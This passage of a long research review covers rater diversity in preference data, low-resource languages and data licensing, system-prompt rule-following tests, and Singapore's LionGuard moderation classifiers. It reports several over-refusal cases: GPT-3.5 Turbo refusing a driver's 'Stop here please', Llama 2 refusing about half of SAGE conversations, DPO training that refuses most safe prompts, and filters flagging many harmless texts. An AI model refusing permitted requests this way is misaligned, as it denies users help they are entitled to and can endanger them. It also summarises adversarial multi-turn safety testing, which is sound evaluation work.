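Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. When only men or only White people chose, the people left out tended to get a model they liked less. A group of 100 White Americans usually picked a model with a higher average rating across the whole population than a representative group of 100 did. Non-White Americans were worse off with that model, which a developer looking only at the average would miss.

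No model suited a majority, and even the most popular one among Americans had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others. The models date from 2023, so the rankings are obsolete, but the simulation still shows why it matters who is on a rating panel.

### When all the candidate answers are alike

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, a rater who wanted a religious one still has to pick, perhaps based on length or tone, and the data won't record that preference.

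To find out how often this happens, the team, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers. Three were written to differ in values, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

The answers varied along two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put personal autonomy first. People in every country varied widely on both scales. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, a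 range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. The main analysis leaves out cases where people chose Llama's default answer, so this figure may understate how many are content with what models usually write.

Developers normally generate candidates independently of one another. Suppose a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time. The chance that a set of four contains at least one is

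1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15

which matches the average the team measured. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more varied wording need not express more varied values. Using several models did little either, since they all leaned the same way.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They implemented it by asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default.

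The researchers then tested whether the extra variety helps training. They took opening messages from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: ordinary answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o picked the candidate that best fitted a chosen value, such as traditionalism, and the team trained models on those choices. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions at expressing the value about half the time, close to chance. With varied candidates, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The varied answers from one model were also more useful for training than PRISM's original answers from 21 models.

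GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so this experiment shows that a model can learn a value when the candidate answers differ on it, but not that people who hold the value would like the new answers. The team also warns against deploying a model optimised for only one of these values.

People chose between answers to create the Community Alignment dataset. In the first round of each conversation, they saw three varied answers and one default answer from Llama.

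| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28–90 |

The raters came from the same five countries and worked in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers separate disagreement between people from differences between prompts. Raters explained their choice in their own words for 44% of the comparisons.

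In the survey, the two value scales explained little of the difference between countries. People within each country disagreed a great deal, so training one model per country would leave most of this disagreement unaddressed. The dataset is a better starting point for models that adapt to individuals or to groups within a country, but pooling all the ratings into one reward model will still favour the most common preference.

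### Languages with little written text

Raters who work in five large languages can't help people who speak a language that models barely handle. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have much less text online, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

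Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, compares three strategies:

- Very multilingual models cover 100 or more languages. Large American companies build most of them.
- Regional models cover about 10 to 20 languages. Universities, governments and non-profits in the Global South build them from smaller datasets.
- Single-language models train on one language, or start from an existing model and fine-tune it for that language.

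A very multilingual model can apply what it learned from English to a language with little text, but that language makes up a tiny part of its training. A regional or single-language model can give the language far more weight, but someone has to pay for each model and keep it up to date. The strategies also overlap. For example, the Llama model that did so well on Japanese culture in Guo and colleagues' tests was a multilingual model given extra Japanese training.

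Machine translation can produce large amounts of training text cheaply, but Stanford HAI warns that the result may lack precision and cultural understanding. Recording speakers avoids this problem but takes longer. In one project, Data Science Nigeria is collecting speech in five languages, including Hausa and Yoruba, while a South African group and its partners record seven more (NTU Singapore, 2025).

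Better language data would remove only one obstacle to using language models, and it wouldn't help people who can't afford to go online. In *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries in May 2025. They also point to expensive mobile data and a lack of digital skills.

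### What the September 2026 commitment promises

On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations signed a joint commitment convened by the Gates Foundation. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as African and Indian language groups such as Masakhane and Karya. The text, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages current models serve poorly to use AI tools "in their own language and voice".

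The signatories say they will build shared language data under open licences, create tests to track progress, turn the data into usable tools, and protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty (a community's control over its own data). They also want communities to benefit through local ownership and support for local research.

The commitment isn't binding, and it includes no sums, no targets for individual signatories and no penalty for missing the goal. It also doesn't define how well a tool must work to count toward the goal, so whether the goal is met will depend largely on the tests used. According to the Gates Foundation's announcement, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), the coalition plans to develop its structure and governance over the following year.

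Signatories will face some public pressure. A secretariat will track each one's commitments, and the foundation may nudge partners to fill gaps, according to the Associated Press report *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (ABC News, 2026). In the same report, Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly acknowledged that its products lag in many African languages. CODI, a coalition for multilingual internet access that also signed, says scale matters only if follow-through matches it.

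Some signatories have made firmer promises elsewhere. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation had already announced a four-year partnership in May, and its aims include language access. Dastin reported for Reuters that the foundation contributes grants and expertise, while Anthropic contributes staff support and credits for using Claude.

### Who owns the data

Much of the language data in existing models came from the web without its authors' explicit consent. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, calls this the "original sin" of many AI tools. Her platform lets communities share datasets on their own terms.

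Even when a community consents to the use of its data, others may get most of the benefit. Under an ordinary open licence, a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company may use a dataset on the same conditions, but the company has the computers, staff and money to turn it into a product first. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL: An experiment in equitable data licensing*, calls this extraction, in which communities supply the data and richer organisations capture its value. Melissa Omino, a Kenyan legal scholar, says in *The NOODL license* that this leaves African developers "relegated to data collectors". Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, made a similar argument when it wrote its own licence, which requires benefits to flow back to the community.

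In response, Omino and Chijioke Okorie designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). Users in developing countries get terms much like those of a standard open licence. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owner specifies, such as money, computing power, training or a role in developing the system. The licence does not prohibit commercial use.

Some supporters of open licences object that NOODL restricts what should be a shared resource. Tarkowski replies that anyone may still use the data, and that identical terms produce unequal results when users have such unequal means. Omino adds that the communities do want to share, but that the current form of openness harms them. Tarkowski's assessment is not neutral, because he wrote for the Mozilla Foundation, whose projects supported the licence.

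He acknowledges NOODL's weaknesses. By April 2026, only one dataset used it, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million Kenyans speak. It is unclear how a community could enforce the benefit requirement against a large company. Chinese companies get the easier terms because China does not count as a high-income country. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, wrote a variant called Esethu that instead distinguishes between users in Africa and everyone else.

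Another risk is that developers will avoid a dataset with extra conditions, leaving the language as poorly served as before. A community may reasonably accept that risk, but its members could disagree about whether to. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) study of African language researchers found that the communities involved often have conflicting interests.

The September commitment leaves this dispute open. It calls for data that every builder can use under open licences, and for local ownership and data sovereignty. A community that releases data under an ordinary open licence gives up most of its power to refuse a user or ask for something in return. The coalition will have to choose between these aims for at least some datasets. The commitment's signatories include companies that want the data and groups that have written or promoted more protective licences.

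### Whether more data gives a group a say

More data from a group can move a model's pooled answers closer to the group's own. But the developer chooses how much of that data to use and can change the amount in the next version without asking anyone.

WinoQueer's respondents influenced what the researchers tested, which most raters can't do. They did not choose the training text, and the people who wrote the tweets probably never knew that a model was trained on them. PRISM's participants picked their own subjects and wrote instructions for how a model should behave, but no developer had to follow those instructions. Kirk and colleagues call such participation "thin" because the people who provide feedback don't usually share in the profits. Community Alignment paid its raters better, but an hourly wage gives them no control over how Meta or anyone else uses their choices.

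*Whose Knowledge?* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) reports that a UNESCO meeting with Indigenous leaders and technology companies in September 2026 asked for more than this. The meeting's conclusions call for Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making power from the earliest stages of a system's design, including over who may use their data and how.

Of these cases, the Dholuo project comes closest to that. People who helped create the recordings took part in workshops on how to share them, and chose the NOODL licence themselves. Their decision covers access to the recordings, but a company that meets the licence's conditions can still decide how a model trained on the recordings will answer Dholuo speakers.

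## Setting a deployment's limits by instruction alone (application-specific tests)

A company that deploys a language model usually controls its behaviour with a system prompt. If models followed these prompts reliably, and companies could write down everything that matters, few companies would need to fine-tune a model for a single product.

### The limits of a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank that operates in one country adds an assistant to its app. The bank's rules are invented examples of what a real bank and its lawyers would have to decide.

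| Kind of limit | What a system prompt can state | What the assistant needs when the customer asks | What nobody wrote down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Discuss accounts, cards and loans, but not tax or shares | The current list of products | How much to say about a joint account when the customer mentions a divorce |
| Audience | Use plain words and assume no financial training | The customer's age and preferred language | What to do if someone else seems to be dictating the customer's messages |
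| Local law | Never recommend a product | The current legal wording for each loan | Whether comparing two loans for a customer amounts to recommending one |
| Facts it can't check | Never quote a rate or balance from memory | Today's rates and the account record | What to say when a customer insists that the record is wrong |
| Handing over to staff | Pass on fraud, complaints and bereavements | Which teams are open | Whether "money's a bit tight" is a sign of serious debt |

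A prompt suits the rules in the second column. PALMS put its rule against medical diagnosis into training data, but the bank can write a similar rule in one line of the prompt and change it when the law changes. Neither fine-tuning nor a prompt written last month can supply the items in the third column, because rates and balances change daily. The app has to look them up and add them to the model's input. The bank can turn some of the last column into rules once it notices the gaps, though this makes the prompt longer.

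Most tests of custom rules cover only what a prompt can state. The *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tests whether models follow custom policies over several turns. Its instructions for generating a company's policies require 8 to 10 allowed behaviours and 8 to 10 prohibited ones. The policies can't use words such as "appropriate", and anyone reading a conversation must be able to tell instantly whether the model followed the rule. This makes scoring cleaner, but it leaves out cases like those in the last column.

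*Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) is closer to the bank's situation because it tests chatbots under combinations of an organisation's policies. But its reconstructed chatbots don't reproduce every internal tool, hidden policy or customer account, so it only partly shows how an assistant would handle the third column.

### Safety tests for different roles (SAGE)

Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAGE* that it isn't enough to test a model's safety with the same questions whatever product it will be used in, as many tests do. Their example is a self-harm test whose results differ between a plain chatbot and a cooking assistant. In their experiment, they used system prompts to create three versions of each model: a chatbot with no special role, a financial specialist and a medical specialist.

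For each version, an automated method generated 100 opening questions on each of three kinds of harm: misinformation, sexual content and violence. A small model, Mistral 7B, then played a user with one of 32 personalities for up to five, six or seven turns. The team tested seven models this way, including GPT-4o and two Llama 2 models, and collected 6,300 conversations. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its judgments closely matched those of three safety experts. The table gives the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply.

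| Role | Misinformation | Sexual content | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 23.6% | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| Medical specialist | 3.0% | 11.2% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Financial specialist | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.7% | 3.6% |

The models did worst without a role. Jindal and colleagues suggest that a role keeps a model focused on its subject. They also suggest that the medical specialist did worse than the financial one because people expect a medical specialist to answer more questions about sex and violence.

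But the opening questions also differed between roles, so the results don't isolate the effect of the role. One question for the financial specialist was how to invest in sex trafficking. A model can easily recognise that question as harmful, and the question is unlikely to lead to explicit writing. Sexual content accounts for almost 90% of the difference between the medical specialist and the chatbot without a role. Putting the same questions to all three versions would have shown how much of the difference came from the role.

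The experiment also used the same three harm policies for every role, so it would not have detected a financial specialist recommending a loan it should only have described. But SAGE accepts any written policy, so the bank could replace these three with its own.

Longer conversations more often contained a harmful reply. The share rose from 5.7% with a maximum of five turns to 6.7% with six and 7.9% with seven, and Jindal and colleagues conclude that safety declines as conversations grow longer. A simpler explanation fits the averages just as well. Suppose every reply has the same small chance p of being harmful, however late it comes, and every conversation runs to its maximum. The chance of at least one harmful reply in n turns is

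1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five turns, a share of 5.7% gives a p of about 1.2%. The formula then predicts 6.8% for six turns and 7.9% for seven, almost exactly what the team found. A bank should still expect more failures in longer conversations, but these averages don't show that the models became more likely to fail on later turns.

The two Llama 2 models produced the fewest harmful replies but refused in about half the conversations. To reward models that avoid both harm and refusal, the team multiplied the share of conversations without harm by the share without a refusal. GPT-4o scored 78% and the smaller Llama 2 model 44%. This score is hard to interpret because every conversation began with a harmful question, so refusing was often the right response. It doesn't show how often a model would turn away a customer with an ordinary request.

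### A car that won't stop

In some products a refusal is itself dangerous. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. One program turns the driver's speech into text. A language model then reads the text and a prompt describing the driving situation, and chooses a script for the car to run.

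The team spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four models, ten each for motorway driving, junctions and parking. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the script for stopping. A test for harmful text alone would not flag GPT-3.5 Turbo's polite refusal.

The models were also slow. GPT-5.2 took an average of 3.1 seconds from speech to action. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 86 metres in that time. Claude took 3.7 seconds. Gemini, which reasons before it answers, took 17.5 seconds on average for the language model's step alone, and its slowest response took 105 seconds in all. A driver approaching a junction can't wait several seconds for a better answer, as a chatbot user might.

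Other errors began before the command reached the language model. During Claude's run, the speech program returned empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system chose to move to the left lane. Asking the driver to repeat the command would have been safer. Deployers have to test the whole system, because a language model that does well on typed questions may still receive garbled input.

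Feakins and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, and 30 commands are too few to estimate how often they do. The refusal came from the oldest of the four models, so such refusals may no longer be common. The delay is harder to dismiss, and no rule in a prompt can guarantee that an answer arrives in time.

They also point out that carmakers have little control over how a general-purpose model was trained. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, suggests stating the values a system should follow, and a system prompt is one way to do this. Some safety experts liken such plain-text instructions to "a fox guarding the henhouse", presumably because the model whose behaviour is in doubt also has to enforce them.

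### How many rules a model can follow

The bank's prompt will work only if the model follows it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, collected prompts that people had written for custom assistants on two public platforms. The prompts contained an average of 5.1 rules specific enough to judge whether a reply followed them, such as "Respond only in English." Instructions like "be humorous" were not counted.

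The team added between one and 20 rules to the prompt for an adventure game. Each rule required a specific text under a particular condition. The team tested five models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, an early reasoning model. The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules rose. The rules did not conflict, the prompts were not especially long and no user tried to make the model break a rule.

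A second test used 14 real prompts, edited for clarity, and 239 handwritten user messages. Some messages fitted the assistant's rules, and others asked for something the rules excluded. For example, one assistant was supposed to write only sales emails, and a user asked it to email Apple's chief executive for help cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o offered to help with a sales email instead, while a small Llama model wrote the requested email. GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the cases and o3-mini passed 83.3%. About half of the cases added a list of banned words to the prompt, which made them considerably harder for the Llama models the team examined.

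These models are now old. In July 2026, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models with 10 to 160 rules at a time. The rules covered things like word counts, required and forbidden words, and the exact opening of the answer, so a program could check them. With 80 rules, no model gave any answer that met them all.

This sounds worse than it is, because one mistake is enough to make an answer fail. If a model follows each rule with probability r, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all N rules with probability r^N.

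| Chance of following each rule | All of 5 rules | All of 20 rules | All of 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 45% |

Eliav gave each model 80 rules and collected 160 answers from it. If a model had followed each rule 99% of the time, about 70 of its answers should have been perfect. The models scored zero, so they must have done worse than that on at least some of the rules, but they could still have followed most of them. A single rule that no model could satisfy alongside the others would also have produced this score.

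The bank's rules also differ from these because only some apply to each answer. An answer about a lost card has to follow the rules on lost cards and a few general ones, but most of the rules on loans don't matter. The conditional rules in the adventure game are a better comparison, though nobody appears to have repeated that test on the strongest models of late 2026.

Eliav also compared placing the rules in the system prompt with placing them in the user's message. With 160 rules, the system prompt worked better for two models and worse for two others, and placement made no difference for the fifth, so a deployer that switches models should retest its prompt. Rewriting the rules as a bulleted list, plain text, prose or a table didn't prevent the collapse at 80 rules either.

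Companies can use other software to do some of the prompt's work. The bank's software can check a customer's age, look up rates, and add the rules on loans only when the customer asks about one. A separate classifier can check the finished answer. Developers also have reason to cut old instructions as models improve. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises them to revisit their prompts to avoid bloated context.

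### Long conversations and long documents

Mu and colleagues also tested whether earlier conversation makes a model worse at following its rules. Before the final message, they inserted 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, either role-play or translation. When they spread the examples over several turns, a Llama model they had fine-tuned to follow system prompts did worse as the number of examples grew. Putting all the examples in one message did not have this effect. This is better evidence than SAGE's that conversation length itself matters, because the longer conversations did not give the model more chances to fail.

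GPT-4o passed 54.6% of all these cases and o3-mini passed 81.5%. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are good at finding the relevant rule and ignoring everything else. That helps a bank, whose customers can wait a few seconds for an answer, but a carmaker may have to choose between a model that follows its rules more reliably and one that answers in time.

A bank's assistant also has to read rates, account records and legal wording. Eliav tested this kind of reading with a fictional world of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could have learned about in training. The models recalled facts from the text almost perfectly until it reached about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the length of a book. Beyond that, accuracy fell sharply, and for one model it differed by as much as 48 percentage points depending on the text's format.

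In 5,760 attempts, the models never invented a fact that was missing from the text. When a text was close to the longest a model could handle, the model often refused to answer. This is encouraging for the bank, since failing to find a rate does less harm than making one up. But the guilds were fictional, so the models had no earlier information about them. The models may well have learned the bank's old rates from the web, and this experiment doesn't show whether they would use the new rates in a document instead.

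### What the laboratories tell models about deployers

Large AI companies train their models to give deployers' instructions a defined level of authority. OpenAI's Model Spec, updated in October 2026, sets out a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the developers' constraints. "Developers" here means companies that build on the model, such as the bank. Most of the other rules are defaults that developers and users can change.

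Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares a deployer to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should generally follow even an unusual restriction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, stated or not. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as concerned more with character and virtue.

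Both companies also want their models to use judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, this matters more as models become smarter and take more consequential actions. Under the Spec, a model should point out information or consequences that a person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them, rather than follow instructions only literally or privately decide what the person "really" wants. The same applies to instructions from developers.

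A customer might ask the bank's assistant to send all their savings to someone they met online a month ago. The prompt tells the assistant to help with transfers and to hand over reports of fraud, but the customer hasn't reported any. An assistant that followed the prompt literally would arrange the transfer, but under the Spec's approach, the assistant should warn the customer about the risk and let them reconsider.

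The bank might want something else, such as having an employee call the customer before the money leaves. Under the Spec, models should also follow relevant professional norms, and a capable model might predict that banks do this, but it has no information about what this bank has decided. Good general judgment makes a bad outcome less likely, but it leads to a reasonable default that may not be the bank's policy.

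Mowshowitz thinks the updated Spec is similar to the old one and solid overall, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. These examples therefore teach a model little about difficult cases, where a deployer most needs help.

### Whether a deployer still needs fine-tuning

The argument for relying on prompts has strengthened as models have improved. o3-mini followed real system prompts much better than GPT-4o did, and the newer models in the car study stopped when the driver told them to. A prompt is also easy to inspect, and the bank would have to repeat at least some of its fine-tuning whenever it changed models.

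The measurements mostly support this argument for a bank with a short list of clear rules, but they give little reason to trust a prompt with dozens of rules if a single mistake could be serious. A model that follows a rule 99% of the time still breaks it in one of every hundred conversations where it applies. The bank should therefore enforce its most important limits outside the model, for example with payment software that can block a transfer regardless of what the assistant writes.

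There is also little direct evidence on how well models use the judgment that the laboratories ask for. Mu and colleagues and Eliav chose rules with clear right and wrong answers. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own test suite for measuring how well models follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

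A prompt can also fail to override behaviours learned in training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined unintended behaviours that models learn from post-training data. Adding the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude greatly reduced these behaviours but did not eliminate them. If such a behaviour conflicts with the bank's rules, a better-worded prompt may not be enough.

Fine-tuning can make a model follow its system prompt more reliably. Mu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conversations that included many real system prompts, first to imitate good replies and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Its pass rate rose from 47.3% to 66.9% on the handwritten cases and from 61.9% to 81.0% on those with unrelated tasks. It also outperformed GPT-4o mini on all the team's tests of following system prompts. Most of the improvement came from the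 pairs. On the cases with unrelated tasks, training on the pairs alone raised the pass rate to 83.3%, while imitation alone lowered it to 29.2%.

The 14 test prompts were not in the training data, so the model had become better at following prompts it had never seen. A model's developer can do this training once for all its customers. The bank would benefit without training anything, though it would still have to write the rules.

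Targeted fine-tuning is more useful when the bank can show what it wants but can't easily describe it. For example, its staff may have handled thousands of messages that hinted at debt or pressure from a relative. The bank could first put a few of their decisions in the prompt as examples, then fine-tune on more of them if that isn't enough. It would need to check that its staff agree with one another, because a model trained on inconsistent decisions would have no clear policy to learn. The audits in *Beyond Single-Policy* suggest that even strong annotators have trouble judging replies when several policies apply.

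## Fine-tuning for one deployment (local content moderation in Singapore and the side effects of narrow training)

Abusive language is hard to define in a system prompt because new slurs appear and the same words can be a threat or a joke. In Singapore, for example, "ceca", the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India, has become a slur for Indian people. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, trained a moderation classifier called LionGuard to catch such language. Because LionGuard is a separate program, it can check users' messages before they reach a chatbot and the chatbot's replies before they reach the user, without changing the chatbot's weights.

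### Collecting and labelling Singlish

Many Singaporeans write in Singlish, an English creole with words from Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese. For *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) collected 8.9 million comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on Singaporean Reddit forums and HardwareZone, a local site notorious for toxic posts. Few were unsafe, partly because forum moderators often remove the worst ones. The team therefore drew 69,000 comments from threads with controversial subjects or offensive words, and another 69,000 from the rest.

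GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 labelled the comments. Their prompt included definitions of seven kinds of harm, explanations of local slang, examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The team dropped a fourth model, Llama 2, because it labelled nearly everything unsafe in a trial. To train the main classifier, which only separates safe from unsafe text, the team kept the 99,597 comments on which all three models agreed.

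The team also asked 95 crowdworkers who understood Singlish to label about 12,000 of the comments, with three workers per comment. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe only 53% of the time. When the workers all agreed and the models all agreed, their labels matched 94% of the time. This is weaker support for the models' labels than it seems, because it excludes every disputed comment. Most comments were also safe, so calling every comment safe would have matched the models more than 90% of the time.

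### How the first classifier worked

LionGuard has two parts. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers x that represents its meaning, and a ridge regression turns these numbers into a score, w · x + b. Training leaves the embedding model unchanged and chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (label − w · x − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where the last term keeps the weights small. This resembles the linear probes that predicted survey answers from a model's activations. Foo and Khoo also tried training the embedding model itself on 500,000 forum comments. That took about three days on two GPUs and barely changed the results.

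They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of texts that are unsafe, here less than 0.1. LionGuard, which used a strong general embedding model and local labels, scored 0.82, compared with 0.68 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.59 for Perspective and 0.46 for Meta's LlamaGuard. The same method scored only 0.19 with an older, weaker embedding model adapted to Singlish.

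At the usual threshold, LionGuard caught 81% of the unsafe texts and OpenAI's service caught 56%. But 37% of the texts LionGuard flagged were safe, compared with 26% for OpenAI's. The comparison favours LionGuard because the test labels came from the same three models as its training labels. The other tools follow their own definitions of harm, so some of their "errors" may be policy differences.

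### LionGuard 2 and its rules

In 2025, GovTech replaced the classifier with one trained on only 26,207 texts, described in *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Of these texts, 20,333 were local forum comments, another 2,098 were comments that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as requests to a chatbot, and the rest came from public English datasets. The texts were labelled by three newer models, chosen because they agreed best with six human annotators.

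The local comments mattered most. The classifier had an average F1 score of 80.3% when trained on them alone, 45.3% when trained on public English data alone, and 81.5% when trained on both. (F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).) Adding machine translations into Malay and Tamil made the classifier worse. Its score on one Tamil test fell from 50.9% with Singlish alone to 23.1% with the translations added. The team suspects that the translations lost the toxicity or got the context wrong.

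LionGuard 2 sends each text to an OpenAI embedding model, which returns 3,072 numbers. A small network with 850,000 weights then uses them to produce one overall score and scores for six kinds of harm. Four of the six kinds have two levels of severity. For hatefulness, for example, the network estimates the probability that the text is at least discriminatory and the probability that it is hate speech, and the second can't exceed the first.

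The labelling prompt also follows Singapore's own rules, which can leave a local minority with less protection. Its list of protected traits comes from the constitution and employment guidelines, which cover race, religion, age and disability, among others, but not sexual orientation. The prompt therefore tells the models to label an attack on gay people as an "insult" instead of "hateful", although the first LionGuard included sexual orientation in its definition of hate. The overall score should still flag such a text, but an agency that blocked only the "hateful" category could let it through.

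### What RabakBench measures

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a benchmark for comparing moderation tools on local language. It contains 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some of the texts are forum comments, some are comments rewritten as requests, and 293 were written by language models to make existing tools fail. Three models labelled the texts by majority vote. Language professionals wrote example translations and checked a sample of the results.

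The table combines results from the two GovTech papers. The first row is a calculation. Since 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, flagging every text gives a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.766 / 1.766, or about 0.867.

| F1 on RabakBench | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every text | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1% | 87.8% | 78.4% | 66.6% | 80.2% |
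| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0% | 69.7% | 66.1% | 7.4% | 51.8% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5% | 68.3% | 74.0% | 73.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

LionGuard 2, GovTech's classifier, does best on Singlish and Chinese, but two newer general-purpose classifiers have a higher average score because they handle Malay and Tamil better. LionGuard 2 does worst on Tamil, which is also the language with the worst commercial tools.

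Flagging every text, as in the first row, scores higher on average than every tool, even though it would be useless in practice. F1 on this test mainly measures how well a tool catches unsafe texts and is a poor measure of how often it blocks harmless ones, which is a reason not to read too much into any of these scores.

The test also favours LionGuard 2. The same three models labelled RabakBench and LionGuard 2's training data, and the 293 adversarial texts targeted five older tools, including the first LionGuard and OpenAI's, but not LionGuard 2. The improvement from 58.4% to 87% that Thian reported in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* was therefore probably smaller than it looks. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) adds that the texts mostly reflect how people talk to one another on forums, not how they talk to a chatbot.

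A smaller test avoids the problem of shared labels. Native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil wrote and labelled 391 difficult cases. LionGuard 2 was right on 85.5% of the Chinese cases, 79.5% of the Malay and 40.7% of the Tamil. Overall it scored 70.6%, just behind Microsoft's Azure tool at 72.6%. Most of these cases were unsafe too, so flagging all of them would have been right 79% of the time.

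*SEA-Guard* (2026) reports false alarm rates from a test covering eight languages. LionGuard 2 flagged 41% of the harmless texts in English, 36% in Malay and 39% in Tamil. Google's ShieldGemma 9B flagged 7% to 9% in these languages, and its F1 was higher than LionGuard 2's in Tamil but lower in English and Malay. The test covers Southeast Asia as a whole, so the rates could differ in Singapore's public services. But a government chatbot that blocked even a fifth of harmless messages would be hard to use. GovTech lets agencies adjust the thresholds to reduce false alarms, but the filter then misses more abuse.

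Content moderation requires local knowledge to avoid false alarms as well as to catch slurs. Chua and colleagues give the example of "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro). Singaporeans commonly say this out of frustration, but most moderation tools classify it as a serious sign of self-harm.

### Retraining the main model instead

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a model's replies rather than block bad ones with a classifier. They fine-tuned SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter model built for Southeast Asian languages. They turned Singlish forum texts into 25,000 training prompts, half of them unsafe. The target replies were refusals written by GPT-4o for the unsafe prompts and SEA-Lion's own answers for the safe ones.

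The team first trained the model to imitate these replies. They then tried two methods that also use bad replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a good and a bad reply to the same prompt, and only the unsafe prompts had both. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only each reply to be labelled good or bad, so it could also use the safe prompts.

| | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
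|---|---|---|---|
| Original SEA-Lion | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Imitation | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Imitation, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| DPO alone | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |

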